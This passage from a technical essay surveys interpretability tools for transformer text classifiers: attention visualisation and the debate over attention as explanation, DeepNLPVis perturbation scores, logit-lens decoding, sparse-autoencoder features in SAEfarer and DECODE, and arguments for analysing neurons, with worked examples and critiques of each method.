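A large model also has too many heads to examine one by one. BERT-Large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 attention patterns for each text. BertViz therefore has an overview that shows each head as a thumbnail, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. A third view displays the individual numbers in the queries and keys. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention faded with distance. Almost all the words had similar queries, and a few positions in the query and key lists accounted for the fading, so the head's attention seemed to depend mostly on distance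 rather than on the words themselves. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys together to show such patterns across many inputs at once.

Lines in the upper layers end at hidden states that already contain information from other words, although they appear to end at single words. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) cites evidence that transformers lose information about the original word at each position in deeper layers, although models trained to fill in masked words recover some of it near the top. A thick line to *good* in layer 10 may therefore carry information that came from *not*.

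### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Many researchers nevertheless presented attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on recurrent classifiers, in which a single attention layer averages the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM. They argued that attention weights could explain a prediction only if they agreed with other measures of word importance and if changing the weights changed the prediction.

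The comparison with other measures used Kendall's *τ*, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB reviews, attention and gradients had an average *τ* of 0.37, which means they agreed on the order of about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Deletion scores agreed with attention even less, at about 0.3. On a task of separating hockey from baseball posts, attention's correlation with gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13. In a simpler model without the LSTM, where each hidden state depends on one word, the correlation on IMDB rose to about 0.65. This suggests that agreement is low because the LSTM mixes information from different words before attention is applied.

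Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, most of the attention fell on "waste", and the model gave a score of 0.01 for "positive". Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed this score by only 0.006. An optimiser also found weights that concentrated on "was" and still gave 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. In that task, a few words identify the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

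Suppose three hidden states would give logits of −4.2, −4.0 and −3.9 on their own, because each encodes the surrounding complaint. Any set of attention weights then produces a logit between −4.2 and −3.9, and a probability of "positive" between 0.015 and 0.020.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the model, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained model would behave that way. An average IMDB review also has 179 tokens whose values combine into a single score, which leaves a great deal of freedom to find alternative weights. Finding them does not make the original explanation false.

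They first checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word the same attention weight lowered the F1 score from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. They argued that attention is no use as an explanation or a test case where it hardly affects accuracy, so they dropped the two news tasks.

Next they trained adversarial models from scratch to imitate the ordinary model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from its own. This worked, though the predictions suffered more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. Finally, they gave the attention weights from both kinds of model to a simple classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. Weights that mark informative words should improve this classifier's predictions.

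| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary attention was the most useful source on three of the four tasks and practically tied on the fourth. Adversarial attention was worse than equal weights on both sentiment tasks. Normal training therefore tends to favour informative words.

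But the adversarial IMDB model itself had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the ordinary model's, although their attention weights differed by 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. A user who opened it in an attention viewer would have seen unhelpful words highlighted next to accurate predictions, with no warning in the display. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such models should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

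Later work has mostly narrowed the claims on both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversarial models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so classification may be an unusually bad case for attention as an explanation. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, also concludes that the answer depends on the task. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), however, repeats the objection that altering attention without retraining creates a model that no training run would have produced.

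The clearest result for transformers is mathematical. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with one attention layer and derived formulas for its word scores. For a text of a few dozen words or more, with a single head, the LIME score of word *t* is approximately

1.5 × (*α*ₜ **u** · **v**ₜ − *α*′ₜ **u** · **v**′ₜ)

where **u** holds the class weights and the primed values belong to an unknown-word token in the same position. The formula contains the attention weight, which explains why attention often correlates with other scores. It also contains the value and the class weights, which attention viewers leave out and which give the score its sign. In one of their sentiment examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while the gradient and LIME scores all ranked other words higher.

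The proof covers one layer without the shortcut connections and nonlinear functions of a full transformer, but extra layers would only add steps between the attention weights and the label. The lines in BertViz therefore show reasonably well where information can travel, but they are a poor guide to which words decided the label.

### How DeepNLPVis measures a word's contribution

*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNLPVis, which perturbs a word's hidden state in one layer and records how the prediction changes. It uses hidden states and predictions, which every neural classifier has, instead of attention weights, so the same display works for convolutional, recurrent and transformer models.

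The size of the disturbance comes from a method by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*. They add random noise to each word's embedding and let an optimiser choose the standard deviation *σ*ᵢ of the noise for each word by minimising

−(log *σ*₁ + log *σ*₂ + …) + *c* × (average squared change in the hidden state)

The logarithms reward large amounts of noise, and the last part penalises noise that changes the hidden state. A word that tolerates a lot of noise must have lost most of its information before reaching that state. For example, if a hidden state is 3*a* + 0.1*b*, the optimal noise for *b* is 30 times as large as for *a*. Guan and colleagues point out that this measures how much of a word's information a layer uses, not how important the word is to the output. They treat the words as independent.

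DeepNLPVis connects the idea to the label. The user first picks two classes, such as "business" and "sci/tech". If the model gives them probabilities *s*ₚ and *s*_q, the normalised score is

*s* = *s*ₚ / (*s*ₚ + *s*_q)

A score above 0.5 favours the first class. The tool then adds noise to the hidden state of word *i* in a chosen layer, runs the remaining layers and computes

Δ*s*ᵢ = average of (score with noise − *s*) / (standard deviation of *s*)

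The size of Δ*s*ᵢ measures the word's contribution. The tool assigns the word to the first class if noise lowers the score, since the word supported that class, and to the second class if noise raises it. By default, the tool treats words with a Δ*s*ᵢ between −0.02 and 0.02 as irrelevant to both classes, but the user can adjust this margin. Li, Wang and colleagues found that longer texts such as IMDB reviews needed a margin of 0.04 to 0.05.

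### From context vectors to a storyline

To find phrases, DeepNLPVis estimates how much information about every input word each hidden state contains. These amounts form the position's context vector. In the first layer, each position contains only its own word. Later, words that belong together absorb information from each other, and their vectors become similar. An invented example with three words shows the change:

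| Position | Context vector in layer 1 (a, good, movie) | Context vector in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| good | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 |
| movie | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 |

In layer 1, all neighbouring words are 1.41 apart. In layer 7, *a* and *good* are 0.95 apart, while *good* and *movie* are 0.14 apart. The tool repeatedly merges the closest neighbours, so it would group *good movie* first and might add *a* later. It starts each layer from the previous layer's groups to keep the display stable.

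Positions in the same group contain a similar mixture of words. This does not by itself show that the model treats them as a unit, because positions can also become similar by all taking in information from the same distant word.

The result appears as a storyline, which visualisation researchers first used to show characters meeting and parting in a plot. Each word is a line that runs through the layers. Its width shows the word's contribution, and its colour shows the class. Words with similar context vectors have lines that run close together on a shared background. Curves between separate lines show information passing between words that are not neighbours.

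The heights of the lines come from an optimisation. If *y* is the height of word *i* in a layer, the cost is

0.4 × [(change in *y* since the last layer)² + 5 if *y* changed at all] + 0.6 × (gap to the previous word − distance between their context vectors)²

The words must also stay in their original order. The first part keeps the lines straight, and the second makes the gaps match the distances. Suppose a line is 3 units from its neighbour, which stays where it is, and the distance in the last layer has fallen to 1. Leaving the line alone gives a penalty of 0.6 × 2² = 2.4. Moving it by 2 units makes the gap exact but raises the penalty to 0.4 × (4 + 5) = 3.6, and moving it by 1 gives 3.0. The line therefore stays straight, even though the word's context has changed considerably. Bends appear only when a change is large or lasting.

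The curves need similar caution. DeepNLPVis draws a curve if it is among the strongest 5% or helps to explain a change in a line's colour or width. A user who sees *good* turn negative next to a curve from *n't* may take the curve as independent confirmation, but the tool may have drawn it because the colour changed.

For the whole dataset, the tool sizes each word by its importance:

importance = log(number of occurrences + 1) × average contribution

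A word that occurs 5,000 times with an average contribution of 0.01 scores 0.09, one that occurs 50 times with a contribution of 0.2 scores 0.79, and one that occurs once with a contribution of 0.5 scores 0.35. The formula therefore gives lower scores to both common filler words and very rare words. Contributions have no sign here, so opposite effects don't cancel as they do in an average of signed word scores. Small pie charts show how often the leading words supported each class.

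### What noise can miss

The published formula has a weakness because it averages signed changes in the score. The noise is equally likely to push a hidden state in either direction, so if the score responded linearly, its rises and falls would average to zero. Any nonzero average therefore comes from the curvature of the response.

Suppose the layers above only add up a logit, and noise in one word moves it up or down by 1 with equal chance. At a logit of 2, the score is 0.881. With noise it becomes 0.953 or 0.731, which averages 0.842, so the score falls and the word counts as evidence for the first class. A word that had lowered the logit would get the same result, because the calculation never uses the word's own evidence. At a logit of −2, every word would count as evidence for the second class.

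Real networks curve in more complicated ways, and DeepNLPVis does show words of both colours in one sentence, but the sign is still less direct than it looks. Averaging the absolute change would measure size more reliably, and replacing the hidden state with a neutral one would make the sign more reliable.

Adding noise can also fail to reveal the importance of redundant words. If "awful" and "dreadful" are each enough to produce a negative label, disturbing only one of them changes little. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes tests that disrupt an activation, which show what was necessary for the output, from tests that restore an activation in a corrupted run, which show what was sufficient. The two kinds of test can give very different results, and DeepNLPVis performs only the first.

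Random noise can also produce hidden states that never occur with real text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise to the embeddings with replacing a word by a similar one. In a large GPT-2 model, noise made the middle layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as word replacement did. In a smaller one, it made an attention head that helps with a name-completion task look harmful. DeepNLPVis limits its noise to what a hidden state can tolerate, which should reduce this problem, but nobody has checked its scores against word replacement.

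In convolutional models, no hidden state belongs to a single word, so DeepNLPVis disturbs all the hidden values that a word affects, which also contain information from neighbouring words. The normalised score can also mislead. If a news model gives "business" a probability of 0.02, "sci/tech" 0.01 and "sports" 0.97, the score for "business" against "sci/tech" is 0.67, even though the model gives "business" a very low probability.

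### Following sentences and finding shortcuts

Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the tool with two language-processing experts. One examined a BERT classifier for SST-2 film reviews and chose a sentence that begins "if this sappy script was the best the contest received" and then calls the rejected scripts astronomically bad. In layer 6, the storyline grouped "was the best the contest received" and coloured it positive. In layer 7, the group received information from "if" and turned negative. The marker token collected information from the second half of the sentence in layers 7 and 10, and the model labelled the sentence negative.

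The expert concluded that BERT had recognised the turn in the sentence. The storyline fits this reading, but "sappy" and "astronomically bad" could produce a negative label on their own. An LSTM that the second expert examined got the same sentence right by relying mainly on words such as "reject" and "bad". Deleting "if" and checking whether "was the best" stays positive would be a better test.

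The expert also looked for words that pushed the model in an unexpected direction. "Dvd" was strongly negative in every layer and occurred in 39 negative and 14 positive training samples. In a positive review that the model misclassified, the storyline showed the negative signal from "dvd" reaching the marker token in layer 10. The expert called this a shortcut, a link between a word and a label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the word's meaning.

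"Care" was also unexpectedly negative, with 191 negative samples and 100 positive ones, but the expert accepted this pattern because reviewers do write "who cares" and "nobody cares". The tool showed the same kind of imbalance for both words, and the expert used knowledge of film reviews to judge them differently. The counts may also overstate the evidence, because SST-2 contains many overlapping phrases from the same sentence and the 53 samples with "dvd" may come from far fewer reviews.

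On AG News, BERT most often confused business with technology stories. One misclassified business story was about Google's plan to sell shares to the public. The tool marked "google" as a technology word from the first layer on. The two mentions of the company reinforced each other in layer 2, and the signal reached the marker token in layer 10. Replacing "Google" with the name of a bank would test whether the word caused the error. However, the expert noticed that many of the misclassified stories were about technology companies, so some of these errors may come from overlap between the categories, which changing the model can't fix.

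### Repairs worth six or seven sentences

The expert corrected contradictory labels on samples containing "superficial" and "attal" and removed "dvd" and "subconscious" from the training texts. After retraining, BERT correctly labelled eight samples that it had previously got wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues do not report how many samples it had previously labelled correctly but got wrong after retraining.

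The expert had also noticed that "love", "little" and "bad" had low contributions in the last two layers, and took this as a sign that the model was not specialised enough. He added an adapter, a small trainable network, to each of the last four layers and froze the other weights. The contributions of the three words rose, and accuracy increased from 93.23% to 93.92%. But the contribution of "love", for example, may have been low because the model had already copied the word's information to the marker token by layer 10, after which noise at the original position makes no difference.

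The second expert worked on an LSTM that takes its inputs from ELMo, an older pretrained language model. The LSTM correctly classified 98.28% of the training data but only 88.53% of new data, and the tool showed that it relied on names and on words such as "with". Its most important positive word was "deceptively", which had occurred in 35 positive samples and one negative one. The expert used distillation, retraining the LSTM to imitate BERT's outputs, and accuracy rose to 89.33%.

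Li, Wang and colleagues call these figures test accuracies, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of the 1,821 sentences in their test set. The nearest possible values to 93.23%, for example, are 93.19% and 93.25%. All four percentages do correspond to whole numbers out of 872, the size of the validation set.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
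| BERT with adapters | 813 of 872 (93.23%) | 819 of 872 (93.92%) | 6 sentences |
| ELMo and LSTM with distillation | 772 of 872 (88.53%) | 779 of 872 (89.33%) | 7 sentences |

An arbitrary percentage with two decimals has about a 9% chance of matching some count out of 872, so four matches would happen by luck about once in 17,000. The figures are therefore almost certainly validation accuracies. Reporting these is common with this dataset because its publishers keep the test labels private. But developers usually also use validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which can make a new version look slightly better than it is.

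A gain of six sentences is also small enough that it could be chance, depending on how many predictions changed in total. If the adapters corrected six sentences and spoiled none, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they corrected 18 and spoiled 12, that figure would be about 36%. The paper gives only the overall accuracies, so either is possible.

Even a real gain would be little evidence for the value of the visualisation. Adapters and distillation are general techniques that a developer might try without looking at a storyline, and the BERT result may include the effect of the corrected training data. A fair comparison would add the same adapters to the uncorrected model, repeat the training with several random seeds and count the errors on sentences not used in the design. The discovery of "dvd" is better evidence for the tool, because it revealed a specific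 pattern in the data that the accuracy figure does not show.

### Decoding hidden states into words

DeepNLPVis shows how much a hidden state matters but not what it contains. One way to read the contents is to predict a word from each hidden state as if it were the model's last. This extends the method of projecting onto the vocabulary from fixed weights to the values computed for a particular text. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for GPT-2 in 2020 and called it the "logit lens".

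Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, built an interactive tool around it for language models that predict the next token. The tool divides a hidden state **x** by its typical size, multiplies it by a matrix **W** with one column per token, and applies softmax:

*P*(token) = softmax(**x** / rms(**x**) · **W**)

Here rms is the square root of the average squared entry. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, but models such as Mistral have two. The input matrix works better for early layers and the output matrix for late ones, so InTraVisTo blends them by default. In layer *ℓ* of *L*, it uses

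**W**_ℓ = (1 − *ℓ*/*L*) **W**_in + (*ℓ*/*L*) **W**_out

In layer 8 of 32, for example, the mixture is three-quarters input matrix. An alternative method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for every layer. Brunello and colleagues rejected it because the tool would then work only with models for which someone has trained the translations.

The main display is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the most likely word, in a darker shade if the probability is higher. A second display draws the flow of information between layers as bands. The width of a band depends on the size of each update compared with the hidden state it joins:

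share = |update| / (|update| + |hidden state|)

This ignores direction. An update that exactly cancels the hidden state gets a share of 50%, as does one that doubles it.

Brunello and colleagues asked a Mistral model to reverse 13843234. It answered 43234381, with the 8 and the 3 swapped near the end. The grid showed an 8 in the output of one late feed-forward block at the point of the error, although the final prediction was 3. They suspected that the model had computed the right digit and failed to pass it on. InTraVisTo lets users test such ideas by replacing one word's component of a hidden state with another's:

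**x**_new = **x** + (**x** · **e**_old)(**e**_new − **e**_old)

Inserting an 8 corrected the swapped digits, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end. The experiment confirms that this hidden state influences the answer, but not that the diagnosis is correct, because forcing an 8 into a late layer would probably produce an 8 whatever had caused the mistake. Many cells in the middle layers also decode to fragments such as "widet" and "ainer", which suggests that the vocabulary describes those hidden states badly.

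The method suits a language model that classifies by answering a prompt, because its labels are words and the grid can show in which layer "negative" overtakes "positive". For a fine-tuned BERT classifier, it is better to compare hidden states with the classes than with the vocabulary, as with its outgoing weights. A tool could do this by multiplying the marker token's hidden state in every layer by the difference between the two classes' weights.

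If this gave −0.2 in layer 4, 1.5 in layer 8 and −2.3 in layer 12, the probability of "positive" would rise from 0.45 to 0.82 and then fall to 0.09. The user could then look for the cause of the reversal after layer 8. The early values would be the least reliable, because training fitted the class weights only to the last layer. A small translation for each layer, as in the tuned lens, would help. With two classes, it would need far less data than a translation into a whole vocabulary.

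## Neurons and sparse features in transformer classifiers

DeepNLPVis shows how much a word's hidden state matters, and InTraVisTo shows which vocabulary word the hidden state most resembles. Both treat the hidden state as a single object, but in a standard BERT classifier it is a list of 768 activations. These can hold several pieces of information at once, for example that the word is a company name and that the article is about a court case. To show these pieces separately, a tool must divide the activations into units that a user can label one at a time.

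### Three possible units

The simplest unit a tool can display is a single entry of the hidden state, which has 768 entries per layer in standard BERT. A tool can also display neurons, the hidden units in the feed-forward part of a layer. Standard BERT has 3,072 of these per layer, and each adds its activation, multiplied by its outgoing weights, to the hidden state. A third option is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and display the features it learns.

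Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because many neurons seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a direction across many units, and these directions overlap.

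An invented hidden state with only two activations can hold three topics in this way:

| Topic | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Business | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| War | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first activation doesn't separate business from war, but the dot products of the hidden state with each topic's direction separate all three topics. For a business text, the products are −0.5 for sport, 1 for business and −0.5 for war, and ReLU sets the negative products to zero, leaving only business.

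If a text is about both sport and business, the hidden state is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The products are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so only the two correct topics remain after ReLU, but at half strength. If a text is about all three topics, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, and SAEs rely on the same assumption.

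### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has to find such directions without being told the topics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns a list of activations **x** into a longer list of features **f**:

**f** = ReLU(**W**_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

**x̂** = **W**_dec **f** + **b**_dec

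Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping most features at zero. A common loss is

|**x** − **x̂**|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. In the two-number example, the rows of **W**_enc and the columns of **W**_dec could both be the three topic directions, and all biases could be zero.

SAEfarer's autoencoder directly limits the number of active features to eight of 6,144 on any token. Its two matrices contain 2 × 768 × 6,144 weights, or about 9.4 million, none of which belong to the classifier.

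The autoencoder is also trained without class labels. It learns features that help to reconstruct the activations, and some of these may be patterns that the classifier does not use. In the last layer, a tool could take the dot product of a feature's column of **W**_dec and the difference between two classes' weights to show which class the feature supports, as it could with a neuron's outgoing weights. SAEfarer instead compares each feature with the classifier's predictions.

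### How SAEfarer ranks features

SAEfarer runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Its Overview tab summarises the dataset, the classifier and the autoencoder. The Feature Table tab sorts the features so the user does not have to read all 6,144.

In the ranking, an article activates a feature if at least one of its tokens does. For each feature, SAEfarer takes these articles and builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of predicted and true class. The user chooses a combination to rank by. To study technology stories that the model mistakes for business stories, the user would choose "Business" as the predicted class and "Sci/Tech" as the true one:

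score = (activating articles with this error) / (all activating articles)

Two wildcards can replace a specific class in the ranking. "Any" stands for every class, so pairing "Sports" with "Any" finds the features that most often accompany a "Sports" prediction. "Different" stands for every class except the other one selected. Combining "Any" with "Different" ranks the features by their overall error rate.

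Each row of the table shows a feature's error rate, its activation rate (the share of articles that activate it) and its top example. A button opens the Feature Detail tab, where coloured lines under each snippet's tokens show the activation. The user can type new text below the snippets to see whether it activates the feature. Kerrigan and colleagues found features for Nintendo consoles, hostages and the first number in a sports score.

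The same tab has a heatmap of class probability against activation. SAEfarer groups articles whose highest activations for the feature are similar and shows the average probability of each class in each group. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the probability of "Sports" is high at every activation level.

The pattern may be flat because even a weak activation is enough to determine the label, or because articles with sports statistics contain so much other evidence that the feature makes no difference. A probability that rose with the activation would be more informative, but it would still be a correlation. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their rankings. The user would have to switch the feature off to find out whether the classifier uses it.

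### A rare feature at the top of the list

The ranking has another weakness, which an invented example makes clear. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 articles, and the classifier labels 150 technology stories as "Business". The user ranks three features by this error:

| Feature | Activating articles | Articles with the error | SAEfarer's score | Share of the 150 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1% |
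| B | 400 | 60 | 15% | 40% |
| C | 2,000 | 120 | 6% | 80% |

Feature A ranks first even though it accompanies only two errors, and it could rank there by chance. A random article has a 1.5% chance of being one of the 150 errors, so among 200 features that each activate on a single article, about three would score 100%.

The activation rate in the table would alert a careful user. A tool could also adjust the score by adding, say, 20 imaginary articles with the average error rate to every feature:

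adjusted score = (articles with the error + 20 × 0.015) / (activating articles + 20)

The scores would then be 10% for A, 14% for B and 6% for C, so B would rank first. The number 20 is arbitrary, but any similar number would prevent two articles from determining the ranking.

The ranking also ignores how strongly a feature is active. With eight active features per token, an article of 50 tokens can activate up to 400 features, and each counts equally even if it is only weakly active on one word. Suppose a feature activates on 100 articles. On 20 of them its activation is 4, and 18 of these are errors. On the other 80 its activation is 0.5, and only two are errors. SAEfarer's score is 20%, although strong activation almost always accompanies an error. Weighting each article by its activation would raise the score:

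(18 × 4 + 2 × 0.5) / (20 × 4 + 80 × 0.5) = 73 / 120 = 61%

Kerrigan and colleagues suggest adding rankings of this kind, because weak activations tend to be noisier and less important.

### How activating examples mislead

Most of the top examples for one of SAEfarer's features mention nuclear weapons, and one mentions atomic bombs. At lower activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, the snippets are about troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan and a prime minister's return to politics. SAEfarer shows the strongest examples by default, so a user would probably label the feature "nuclear weapons", even though its score in the ranking also depends on the articles about conflict in general.

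A feature for the Space Shuttle has the same problem. Its weaker examples include the word "shuttled" in a story that is not about space and the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take the phrase to refer to the aircraft carrier, but it fits the starship in *Star Trek* at least as well, and the snippet is too short to show which is meant.

Short snippets also make a feature hard to test. The hidden state at a word depends on the whole article, so pasting only the snippet into SAEfarer's text box can produce a different activation. Users in the pilot study asked to see the full articles.

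Even full articles can mislead if they all come from one dataset. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described how BERT's neurons can seem to mean different things in different datasets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two numbers, one rising with talk of money and the other with talk of injuries. Its top examples would all be about money in business news, where injuries are rare, and all about injuries in match reports. Someone who saw only one set of examples might conclude that the neuron responds to a single topic, and would have to compare both sets to find the mistake.

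Developers of a classifier often have only one labelled dataset, so they can easily miss this. SAE features have the same problem, because their activating examples also come from a particular collection of texts. testingthewaters (2026) raises the issue again in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to recent claims about readable neurons. Interpretability is partly meant to predict what a model will do in unexpected situations, and familiar text may be a poor guide to those.

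### Checking 16,384 features with DECODE

Large collections of features need automatic labels. Neuronpedia, an online tool for exploring SAE features, has a page for each feature with its activating examples, written descriptions and scores for how well the descriptions fit. Users can search the descriptions or test their own text. Language models usually write the descriptions and often score them too, so an error in a description may also go unnoticed in the scoring.

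DECODE helps experts check these labels. Kim and colleagues applied it to 16,384 SAE features from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They took 20 activating examples for each feature, five from each of four activation ranges, so the examples included weak activations. Three language models each wrote a description of each feature, and each description received three scores for how well it separated activating text from other text.

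DECODE also measures how far the three models' descriptions agree. It splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each model has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group's weight counts fully if the group contains phrases from all three models, half if it contains phrases from two, and not at all if it contains phrases from only one. The agreement score is the sum of these weights divided by three.

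For example, suppose the first model writes "missing items" and "legal text", the second writes only "absence", and the third writes "things left out" and "footnotes". The three phrases about absence form a group with a weight of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. The other two phrases have no match, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67. High agreement does not guarantee that a description is right, because the models may share a bias.

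The experts then work through three stages. They first compare pairs of features with similar directions to find concepts split arbitrarily between two features. In one pair, one feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activated the other. Each feature's description was accurate, so someone reading one page at a time would have missed the problem.

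Next, the experts decide whether each remaining feature has a good description. If it doesn't, they look for the cause. The description may miss a pattern in spelling or wording, or a pattern in the context. Or the feature may have no clear pattern, which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation.

Three experts each spent about two hours on this task. A classifier learned from their decisions and labelled the features they hadn't inspected:

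| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Going by the labels in the table, roughly half of the features have a good description and most of the rest have no clear pattern. Better descriptions would not help with noisy features, so Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the autoencoder. But each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier supplied more than 99% of the labels.

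To test the labels, one of the researchers and a language model independently judged the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The researcher then read the language model's reasons and chose the final answers. Kim and colleagues compared several sets of labels with these answers, using the macro F1 score:

| Source of the labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
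| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| Only the classifier's labels | 0.23–0.29 |
| Only one expert's hand labels | 0.60–0.65 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Most of the large apparent improvement over the automatic scores came from replacing the classifier's guesses with hand labels, rather than from pooling the experts. All 233 features had a hand label from at least one expert, so the pooled result contains none of the classifier's labels. It is no better than the experts' individual hand labels, and majority voting corrected only nine more labels than it made wrong. The figure of 0.62 therefore measures how well experts label features they have inspected, not the quality of the labels for all 16,384 features.

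The classifier's low score may be partly due to the choice of features. DECODE directs experts to ambiguous cases, so the 233 features were probably harder to label than average. The figures of 45% to 51% are rough estimates.

Human inspection helped most clearly in finding noisy features. Individual experts identified 67% to 87% of them, whereas automatic scores alone identified only 10% and marked 58% as well explained. A developer who trusted a Neuronpedia-style score could therefore accept many features that have no clear meaning.

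Kim and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, which generates text, and did not test a classifier, so the proportions may be different for a model like BERT. A classifier's features might be easier to interpret because the model has a narrower task, or harder because fine-tuning has changed its hidden states.

### The case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that tools should go back to displaying neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples of superposition and now thinks researchers misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he says the neuron that fires for both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

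Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. For comparison, in 2023 an automated project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

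He explains many apparently mixed neurons by how they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then responded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron combined unrelated patterns.

The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure. By his standard, SAEfarer's nuclear-weapons feature might also count as doing one job, with general conflict treated as a related topic. Kim and colleagues' experts, however, looked for a description that fitted all the examples, including the weak ones. The 90% figure for neurons therefore can't be fairly compared with the 45% to 51% for SAE features.

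Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that clearly mattered most.

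They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description such as "Colorado" would separate most passages about the state from random text without showing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, the language model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neurons.

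Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

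Neurons have a practical advantage for interactive tools because their weights are already part of the classifier. A tool could show which text activates a neuron, how strongly it activates, and its incoming and outgoing weights, without anyone having to train another network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that neurons are as sparse as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which would remove one of the main reasons for training one.

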